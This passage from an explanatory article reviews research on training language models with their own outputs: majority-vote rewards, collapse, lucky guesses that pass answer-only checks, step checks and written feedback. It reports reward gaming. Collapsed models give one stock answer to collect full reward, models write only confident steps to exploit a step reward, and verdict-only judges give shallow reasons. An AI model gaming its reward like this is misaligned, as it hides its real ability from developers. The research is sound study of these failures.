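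Sick and colleagues also tested what happens when the self-written answers are wrong. With the filters off, replacing 75% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the MMLU score from 42.7% to 40.8%, still above the model's score before training. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the score fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. They argue that a wrong answer in the prompt influences the teacher only as far as it is plausible to the model.

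Filtering for agreement protects against wrong answers in which the model has low confidence, but a blind spot is an error that the model rates as plausible. A model that has learned a rule incorrectly may give the same wrong answer when the question is paraphrased or placed in a new prompt. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still enter the training data because their filter measures agreement, not correctness.

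The loop's own filters also couldn't show when to stop or whether the model was getting worse at other skills. The researchers scored the model against MMLU's answer key and found that seven rounds worked best. When they trained one model on topics from three areas at once, its score on a separate set of competition mathematics problems fell from 56.5% to 51.6%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had each model write one program per problem, then fine-tuned it on those programs. They ran no tests and removed only empty or one-line responses. The training data differed from the model's usual output because of how they sampled it. They raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, but limited each token to the model's top candidates.

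The researchers explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, such as the start of a function, several continuations could work. At others, only one token is right, but the model still gives many wrong ones a small probability. Training on the restricted samples removes much of that probability while preserving the choice between good approaches. Changing the original model's temperature affects every position at once, and the best score it achieved this way was 43.5%.

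The model can improve without learning from correct programs. In one test, the researchers sampled at such a high temperature, without restricting the choice of tokens, that about 62% of the outputs contained no code. Training the model on these outputs still raised its score from 42.4% to 48.1%.

Like sharpening, this kind of training should reduce occasional errors, but it has no evident way to correct a mistake that is already the model's most likely choice. The success rate over five attempts also rose on hard problems, from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model did not lose variety at that scale. But Song and colleagues saw variety fall only with many more attempts and over several rounds, and this experiment had one round.

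*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found gains that accumulated across rounds of code self-distillation, but its loop ran each program and kept only those that passed a strict check. The gain on new tasks rose roughly linearly as the share of accepted programs that were correct increased from 25% to 100%.

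## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace an outside check?

Sick and colleagues used agreement to decide which questions to keep. Agreement can also take the place of the answer key. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one:

*r*(*y*) = 1 if the final answer in *y* is the most common in its group, and 0 otherwise.

This is called a majority-vote reward, although the winning answer often gets less than half of the votes. It works on any question where a program can compare final answers, even if nobody knows the correct one. It also adds almost no computation, because methods such as GRPO already sample a group of answers to each question.

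### How a vote helps or harms on a single question

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and the right answer is 12. Three of its answers are 12, and the others are 9, 10, 14, 15 and 24. 12 wins the vote because no wrong answer appears more than once. When GRPO treats the winning answer as correct, it gives each 12 a score of about 1.3 and every other answer about −0.8, the same scores it would give with an answer key.

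Now suppose the model tends to count everything twice on questions of this type. Four of its answers are 24, three are 12 and one is 9. The majority answer is 24, so GRPO gives each 24 a score of 1 and every other answer −1. Training then makes the right answer, 12, less likely. In terms of the odds derived earlier, the checker always accepts this error and never accepts the right answer.

The error then wins the next vote more easily. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state where this ends. If *ŷ* is the answer that the model is most likely to give to a question *x*, then under a majority-vote reward

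π(*ŷ* | *x*) → 1 as training proceeds,

whether or not *ŷ* is right. When two answers are nearly tied, a small sample can give the vote to the less likely one, so chance may decide which of them takes over.

If training on one question had no effect on the others, the model's accuracy would settle at the share of questions on which the starting model's most common answer was right. Real training runs have ended both above that level and far below it.

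### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of competition mathematics. In one set of runs, the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, and in another it came from an answer key. Each training step used 16 questions and 32 answers to each. They then tested the models on three other sets of competition problems.

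On two of the collections, the vote worked about as well as the answer key. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the two runs improved together at first. The run with the vote peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then lost most of its accuracy, while the run with the answer key kept improving. The vote run's peak score was about 75% of the answer key run's final score and roughly double the untrained model's score.

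The reward jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question, and it earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier collections also ended in collapse.

The convergence result doesn't predict that a model will give the same answer to every question, because convergence would leave it with a separate answer to each. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives one answer to every question gets as much reward as a model that solves them all. On difficult problems, giving that one answer may be easier to learn than finding the solutions. Voting probably helps the model begin to favor a single answer on these problems. If nearly all of its attempts at a hard question differ,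 an answer such as 1 needs only two or three votes to win, and each win can make the model more likely to give that answer to other questions too.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The problem is to find the mass of sucrose needed to make a solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. The model calculates that 0.2 moles are needed, multiplies by 342 g per mole and correctly gets 68.4 g, but then gives 0 as its final answer. Every other sample also ends in 0, so the answer receives the full reward. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model derives the right formula and again answers 0. The vote compares only final answers, so the contradiction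 between the reasoning and the answer doesn't reduce the reward.

Rahman and colleagues compared several models from the Qwen and Llama families, training each on 1,024 problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, made lasting gains with the vote. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Even these runs started with an answer key, which the researchers used to select problems that each model solved in some but not all of sixteen attempts.

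### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the majority-vote reward to train a model on the test questions without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were right more often on average than its majority answers had been before. The model must therefore have improved on questions where the vote was initially wrong.

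Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions together. Each question produces a gradient, which specifies how far and in what direction to move the model's weights, and training adds up the gradients before moving the weights once. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients accounted for the rest. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question. It does harm only if the wrong votes on many questions push the weights the same way.

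For *B* gradients of typical length ℓ, the length of their sum follows from

length² = *B*ℓ² × (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is their average alignment: 1 if they are identical and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients on Qwen3-4B-Base. On questions with a right majority, the gradients from an answer key had an alignment of 0.022. The errors that voting introduced had an alignment below 0.001, about the same as gradients from random rewards.

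Even an alignment as small as 0.022 matters in a large batch. If every gradient has length 1, the formula gives a combined length of about 41 for 256 gradients. Suppose the vote is wrong on 77 of the 256 questions and each wrong vote adds an unaligned error, also of length 1. Those errors have a combined length of only about 9. Doubling the batch widens the difference, because the aligned part grows with *B* and the unaligned part only with the square root of *B*.

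Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from voting matched the direction of the update from an answer key, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions that the model sometimes got right. The combined update still favoured right answers on 82% of those questions.

In another test, the researchers reversed the answer key's verdicts either at random or by a rule that, on every question, rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they are partly opposite. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

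| Verdicts reversed | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At the same error rate, random mistakes left the direction of training intact, while consistent ones ruined it. A model's scattered slips resemble the random mistakes, but a blind spot that recurs across tasks, such as skipping the word "positive", is closer to the consistent ones. If it wins the vote on many questions, its effects should add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail where a model has widely shared misconceptions.

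They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with each kind of reward. Before this training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems outside the training set. After 20 steps with the vote as the reward, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It went from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68.

Training with the answer key still worked better than training with the vote. On the full set of 500 test problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote and to 84.5% with the key. The results were much closer for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with the vote and 26.2 with the key. Training with the vote had mostly made the model give its majority answer more reliably. On the training questions, the gap between the reward and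 true accuracy barely changed with the key but grew from 9 to 15 points with the vote, so the vote-based reward increasingly overstated the model's accuracy.

Cancellation within a batch doesn't rule out a later collapse. Over nine of the training steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than randomly directed errors would have. And once a model starts answering 0 or 1 to everything, its errors are no longer specific to each question, so they probably stop cancelling. Batch size may also matter. In the three models Wilson and colleagues checked, the shared signal outweighed the variation between questions only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions, and Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16. But Rahman and colleagues used 64 and still saw collapses, and doubling the batch from 256 to 512 did not close the gap between the vote and the answer key.

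### What separates success from collapse

Training on easier questions delays collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to the accuracy from training on all of DAPO with an answer key. They could choose this third without an answer key by taking the questions on which the model's answers agreed most. The reward on these questions soon levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from agreeing more. Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training might still end in collapse.

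A very small set of questions can have a similar effect. The researchers also tried test-time training on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. For nearly every problem, the model's samples soon agreed on one answer, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model settled on an answer to each problem before it could learn a stock answer. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the model learns nothing more from it. The training improved only slightly on a majority vote among the original model's answers.

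Rahman and colleagues got a majority-vote reward to improve Llama-3.2-3B, which had previously failed with voting, by first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The gains were largest when the model had also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a right answer, so an outside check shaped the model before the voting began.

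It also matters which version of the model supplies the votes. With a plain majority-vote reward, the model can raise its score by changing which answer wins. Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by collecting the votes once, before training, and using the winning answers as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as when the votes came from its current version. Many of the fixed answers were presumably wrong, but a model can still improve with a flawed key. In a related test, Rahman and colleagues replaced right answers in the key with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted, although Llama models got worse once corruption reached 50%.

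A drawback of fixed votes is that they do not improve with the model. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues compared the current model's votes with those of the untrained model on the same questions. Their accuracy was similar, with the majority right on 35% of questions for the current model and 33% for the untrained one. But the current votes delivered 98% of the useful part of the update, and the old votes only 63%.

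Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, look for a middle way, with three designs:

- **Rephrased questions.** The model answers a question and a reworded version of it. The majority answer to each version serves as the key for the other.
- **A slowly updated teacher.** A second copy of the model supplies the votes. As in the loop by Sick and colleagues, its weights are a running average of the student's, and here they change more and more slowly as training goes on.
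- **Both together.** The teacher votes on one version of a question, and the student trains on the other.

The researchers report that training stayed stable with these designs where other self-rewarding methods collapsed. On mathematics tests, the designs beat those methods by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 7.5 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH collection. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the other tests are competition mathematics.

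| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

The new designs beat plain voting on three of the four tests and lost to it on AIME, the hardest. They beat the answer key only on GSM8K. The untrained model probably scored low on GSM8K more because it had trouble with the expected answer format than because it had trouble with the arithmetic, since it already solved most of the harder MATH-500 problems.

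Neither change stops a stock answer from earning reward. A model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to every rephrased question, and a slow teacher that keeps following such a student will eventually vote for 1 as well. The designs only make this state harder to reach. Consistent errors can also survive rephrasing, just as they can pass the filter that Sick and colleagues used.

CoVo, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, uses a model's reasoning as well as its final answers. At each step of a solution, it measures how likely the model is to give each of the answers found in its samples. It rewards solutions in which the solution's own final answer becomes the most likely one early and stays so. On MMLU, the solution's own answer was the most likely one at an average of 82% of steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. A solution whose steps lead to 68.4 but whose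 final answer is 0 should score badly, provided that another sample answers 68.4. If every sample answers 0, CoVo has no alternative to compare it with.

CoVo's gains over majority voting were small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL, which uses majority voting, and 67.4% with GRPO and an answer key. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that CoVo's rewards stayed accurate for longer than majority votes during training. But a model that has learned a wrong rule can apply it consistently from the first step of its reasoning, and CoVo would reward that.

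The simplest protection against collapse is a small outside check, which scores the model during training on problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests, so they could stop training there and keep most of the gains. The known answers never entered the training data.

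## Which errors survive when only the final answer is checked?

Shafayat and colleagues used known answers only to decide when to stop training. STaR and ReST-EM use an answer key in every round to filter the training data, but the key contains only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also passes the filter.

Whether a lucky guess counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi count it as a false accept if the goal is valid reasoning. Faulty reasoning also matters to a developer who only wants right answers, because it can produce wrong answers to other questions. A model that adds where it should multiply gets the right total for two bags of two apples, but answers 7 instead of 12 for three bags of four.

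### Why some questions let more lucky guesses through

Checking only the final answer catches more reasoning errors when the right answer is hard to reach by accident. Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they tested STaR. In arithmetic, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong answer, so the check caught it. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing is right about 20% of the time, and simple heuristics, such as comparing the meanings of the question and the options, raise this to about 30%.

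Many of the faulty rationales in CommonsenseQA were circular. The model stated that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, asserted that one option had it, and chose that option without explaining why. Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks where guesses are often right, such as yes-or-no decisions, would produce many poor rationales. They left open how to filter these out.

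The made-up numbers in the table illustrate how much the type of question matters. In this example, the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts, and those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time.

| Type of question | How often faulty reasoning reaches the right answer | Lucky guesses among accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 2% | 5% |
| Five options, random choice | 20% | 34% |
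| Five options, simple heuristic | 30% | 44% |
| Two options, random choice | 50% | 56% |

Adding more options helps only with random guesses. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the success rate of faulty reasoning, *f*, as a mixture of guessing and systematic preference:

*f* = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*k*,

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *k* measures how strongly the model prefers the right option despite its faulty reasoning. With four options, λ = 0.5 and *k* = 0.6, *f* is 42.5%. Doubling the number of options lowers it only to about 36%. Replacing implausible wrong options with tempting ones, so that *k* falls to 0.3, lowers it to 27.5%.

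### Does training reduce the share of lucky guesses?

An answer key can favour sound reasoning without checking it, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *s* the rate at which sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of samples, the average scores are

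(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)/σ for sound reasoning and −*p*(*s* − *f*)/σ for faulty reasoning.

Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever *s* exceeds *f*. The odds calculation for filtering gives the same result. In the two-option example, the odds of sound reasoning grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per round, so its share of attempts rises from 30% to 44% after one round and to about 89% after five.

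STaR provides some early support for this. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales. But they also preferred these rationales to human-written ones, which Zelikman and colleagues took as a sign that good human rationales are hard to collect.

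In a longer run, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO, the collection of hard mathematics problems that Shafayat and colleagues also used. Another model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 steps, Qwen correctly answered most of the easier training questions nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

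In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less improvement. They used Qwen3-32B to judge three models' solutions to DAPO problems, and it classed 20–40% of the solutions with right answers as lucky guesses. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key, its accuracy rose, but lucky guesses stayed at about 30% of its right answers. If accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% while that share stays at 30%, lucky guesses also double, from 12% to 24% of all the model's solutions.

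The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain part of the difference. The theorem also assumes a single success rate for all faulty reasoning, much as Rad and colleagues used one false-accept rate for every kind of error. In practice the rate varies, so flaws that seldom lead to a wrong answer on the training questions are the most likely to survive. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases can grow stronger if they happen to produce right answers.

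### Five rounds with and without checks on the steps

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether removing lucky guesses lets a model keep improving for more rounds of training on its own solutions. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Zhang compared five ways of choosing which solutions to train on.

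The strictest filter required a correct final answer and applied three further checks. A program recalculated the arithmetic it could find in the solution and required at least 80% of the calculations to be correct. It also checked for quantities that changed without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. In one example, the model writes 9 × 5 = 50 but still gives the correct final answer, 45. Checking only the final answer misses this mistake, but recalculating the step reveals it.

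In the first round, 78% of the solutions had the right answer. The step checks rejected about 34% of these, which is within the range Ding and colleagues found with a different kind of check. The table shows accuracy on new GSM8K problems after each round, starting from 80.5%. The last column shows accuracy after five rounds on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that Zhang did not use for training and on which the starting model scored 45.5%.

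| What the loop trains on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Solutions that match the majority answer | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Solutions with the right answer | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and step checks | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 51.2% |
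| Step checks and preference training | 84.5% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 51.8% |

Answer-only filtering produced most of its gain in the first two rounds, while the loop with step checks was still improving in the fifth. This difference would not have been visible after one round, when answer-only filtering was slightly ahead. Scores for the same model varied by one to two percentage points between runs, so the small decline after round 3 may be noise. The final gap of 5.2 points between the two methods is harder to attribute to noise.

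Results from the arithmetic check suggest that faulty reasoning persisted under answer-only filtering but did not compound. In the first round, 15.9% of the solutions with right answers failed this check. By the fifth round, the figure was 15.3% with answer-only filtering, 21.2% with no filter and 9.1% with step checks. Answer-only filtering thus prevented the increase that occurred without a filter, but it hardly reduced the share of right answers reached through bad arithmetic. Zhang, by contrast, attributes the plateau to faulty reasoning that compounds from round to round.

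Selecting solutions by majority vote worked nearly as well as checking them against the answer key on GSM8K, and better on MATH-500, by 48.0% to 46.2%. The MATH-500 difference is only nine problems out of 500 and could be chance, but it could also have a real cause. If only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, checking against the key keeps it, but the vote usually rejects it. Ding and colleagues found that lucky guesses were most common on problems the model rarely solved, so the vote may have removed some of them while accepting wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

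The last row of the table shows the results of adding training on pairs of solutions with the same right answer, one that passed the step checks and one that failed them. Before this training, the model favoured the solution that passed in 46% of the pairs, slightly less than chance. Afterwards, it did so in 63%. The extra training raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The step checks missed many kinds of error. Under the 80% rule, a solution with five calculations passed even if one was wrong. The program could read only about three to five calculations in the average solution, and a solution with none it could read passed the arithmetic check automatically. The apples example would pass every check, because 2 + 2 = 4 is correct arithmetic even when the problem calls for multiplication.

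A stricter check can also reject sound work. In the study of leaky Python tests described earlier, only about 48% of the programs that looked like false accepts were actually wrong. The others included acceptable programs that had failed a defective extra test. In the GSM8K study, an audit of 100 rejected solutions put false rejections at no more than 3.5%, so the problem was probably minor there.

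The experiment covers only one model, with four billion parameters. None of its five conditions trained on a random two thirds of the right-answer solutions, which would have separated the effect of cleaner data from that of less data. Some of the gain in every condition may also have come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit, which was 1,536 during training and 2,048 during testing.

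### Harder problems, less varied solutions

STaR's answer filter also skews training toward easy problems, because the model solves them more often. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each problem in a set of science questions appeared in the training data over ten rounds. Easy problems appeared 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice.

Sampling hard problems at a higher rate corrected the imbalance but let more faulty reasoning through. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 100 accepted solutions for each method on four sets of questions. Compared with ordinary STaR, sampling harder problems raised the number of lucky guesses by 9% on average. The odds calculation predicts this increase because the model produces fewer sound solutions on hard problems, so lucky ones make up a larger share of those accepted.

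To remedy this, Koh and colleagues mixed in easier problems while the model was weak and phased them out as its accuracy on the training problems rose. Their method, AdaSTaR, had the best test accuracy on all six sets of questions and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. They also left out STaR's hints on mathematics because the hints made the models worse, which supports Singh and colleagues' preference for repeated sampling.

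A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can also lose abilities while its accuracy rises. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on solutions filtered by final answer. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. In Mistral-7B, which they examined more closely, both right and wrong solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

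Some of the models also got worse at harder, related problems. After repeated fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored lower on algebra problems from MATH. Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions raised the overall algebra score, but the gains came from the easier problems, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Training on GSM8K doesn't always lower MATH scores, though. Zhang's answer-only loop also used GSM8K and ended 0.7 points above its starting score on MATH-500.

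Wu and colleagues also looked at the problems that Mistral-7B seemed to have learned to solve. The model from the first round could already solve nearly all of them within 64 tries. The researchers concluded that later rounds mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce.

Lucky guesses weaken that conclusion. On a five-option question, random guessing would almost certainly hit the right answer at least once in 64 tries (1 − 0.8⁶⁴ is nearly 1). Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. When only final answers were checked, the original Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, given enough tries. When the reasoning also had to be right, the further-trained version stayed ahead on two recent mathematics competitions, even with 1,024 tries. The difference was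 less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set that included many physics questions.

### Newer tests on reasoning models

The models in the 2022 to 2024 experiments wrote fairly short solutions. Reasoning models write much longer ones, which leaves more room for steps that have little to do with the answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models that reason about images and text, rewarding only the final answer. Training improved accuracy, but it also raised the share of solutions whose reasoning and answer did not match, from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Checking only the final answer does not detect this mismatch.

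Rewarding individual reasoning steps reduced these mismatches only slightly. Ranking several solutions to the same question against one another worked better, both improving accuracy and reducing mismatches.

Long solutions can also be repetitive without containing an error. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the models' own answers to MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. They measured repetition by removing reasoning steps that closely resembled earlier ones and calculating the share that remained. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was less accurate and wrote longer answers after training on the most repetitive solutions with correct answers than after training on a random selection of solutions with correct answers. Training on the shortest solutions made answers shorter but also lowered accuracy, presumably because some of the longer reasoning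 was useful.

Zhong and colleagues then filtered out repetitive solutions and recovered some of the failed ones. If the model had stated the right answer partway through a failed attempt and then abandoned it, they cut off the reasoning at that point and asked the model to answer. Together, these changes raised average performance by up to 10.9% and reduced the computation needed to answer by up to 42.4%. However, a model working through multiple-choice options may briefly choose the right one for a bad reason, so this method could turn failed attempts into solutions that are right only by luck.

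The same weakness affects models trained as checkers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judge models rewarded only for the right verdict with ones also rewarded for good reasons. Both kinds earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but the verdict-only model's reasons became more superficial during training and ended up scoring about 24% lower. Such a judge's explanations could mislead a developer trying to find out why it accepted an answer.

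### Correcting reasoning that the answer key accepts

Removing every lucky guess from the start may slow learning. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to detect lucky guesses and penalised them as heavily as wrong answers. The model trained this way improved more slowly at first but ended well ahead of one trained on answers alone. They concluded that lucky guesses help a weak model make early progress but later hold it back.

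FAPO, their method, uses a milder penalty. A sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a lucky guess 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a lucky guess changes as the model improves. In a group with one sound solution, two lucky guesses and five wrong answers, the average is −0.5, so training makes the lucky guesses more likely. Once the group has four sound solutions, two lucky guesses and two wrong answers, the average is 0.25, so training makes them less likely.

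The method improved results on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, and it reduced the share of lucky guesses. It depends on a second model to find the faulty steps, a four-billion-parameter detector that Ding and colleagues trained on labels from Qwen3-32B. The detector may therefore have learned some of Qwen3-32B's blind spots.

Checking steps also gives the model a new way to exploit the reward. In another version, Ding and colleagues based the reward on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first detected error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, and its progress stalled after some early gains.

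People can instead correct the reasoning directly, and a few corrections may be enough. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024) trained CodeLlama-7B to answer questions about pictures by writing short programs that call other models to find and describe objects. The training loop used about 10,000 questions of roughly 100 types and kept every program that produced the right answer.

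In one example, the question was about an empty plastic basket, but the untrained model's program never checked whether the basket was plastic. Such a program still gives the right answer if the only empty basket in the picture is plastic. The model improved at first, but further rounds of training reinforced programs that reached the right answer through faulty logic, and accuracy fell.

To stop the decline, Khan and colleagues looked for question types on which training accuracy was falling. For each, they found one failed program with faulty reasoning and corrected it by hand. The model then saw the corrected program as an example whenever it wrote programs for that type of question. With these corrections, training remained stable for ten rounds, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, compared with 53.9% for GPT-3.5. The trained model also did better on two other sets of picture questions.

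The corrections covered only faults that had produced wrong answers. A faulty program that gave right answers on the training pictures would not have lowered training accuracy, so this procedure would not have led anyone to examine it.

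## What does written feedback from outside add?

Khan and colleagues corrected faulty reasoning by rewriting whole programs. Writing a comment usually takes less work, and a comment can also point out flaws in text that has no answer key, such as a summary. In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a model revises its drafts using such comments and then trains on the revisions. Researchers have compared these revisions with ones the model made without comments to find out how much the comments add.

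### Flaws that a model fixes only when told

Scheurer and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 revise its own summaries of Reddit posts, with and without a person's comment on each summary's most important flaw. People then ranked the revisions against the drafts and judged whether each revision fixed that flaw.

| Version | How often people preferred it to the draft | How often it fixed the main flaw |
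|---|---|---|
| Revision without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a person's comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| New summary written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

If the comment never stopped the model from fixing a flaw it would have fixed anyway, the model could fix about 31% of the main flaws alone and another 19% only when told about them. The other half remained after the revision even though the comment described them. Choosing the best of five revisions reduced the share of flaws that remained to about 43%.

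The model probably noticed fewer than 31% of the flaws by itself, because rewriting a summary can remove a flaw by accident. Some flaws may also have been hard to avoid within the 48-token limit, since even human-written summaries addressed the main point of the comment only 74% of the time.

The comments had a smaller and less certain effect on overall quality. People preferred the revision 4.5 percentage points more often when the model had received a comment, but the rates with and without comments each have a standard error of about two points. Most of the general improvement came from asking for a revision at all. A developer who measured only overall preference might conclude that comments add little, even though they greatly increased the number of main flaws the model fixed. The further gain from choosing among five revisions is hard to attribute, because the researchers didn't try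 the same selection on revisions made without a comment.

A model also has to be able to follow written feedback. In a simpler test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

A model trained on the revisions kept some of their advantage over the drafts. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 revisions, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 31.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% when it was trained on the unrevised drafts. Revision therefore added about four points, again with a standard error of nearly two points on each figure. With only 100 training examples, revisions and drafts gave the same result.

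Training on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, even though those summaries were better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more closely because they were more like the text it already tended to write. They also trained the model to write a comment and then a revision, so that it could later criticise its own drafts. In a separate evaluation, this model's summaries won 26.1% of comparisons, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on revisions alone.

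Comments and simple preferences seem to teach a model different things. The researchers trained another model on people's choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Its picks from the original model's output won 45.1% of comparisons with human summaries. Its picks from the ILF model's output won 50.8%, about level with the human summaries.

### Human comments and model-written comments

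The code version of ILF needed far less data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on 78 repaired programs. They tested it on 100 new tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, and compared it with copies fine-tuned on programs from other sources.

| Fine-tuning data | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
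| Reference solutions from MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs and comments by InstructGPT, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Repairs and comments by InstructGPT, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by a model using people's comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

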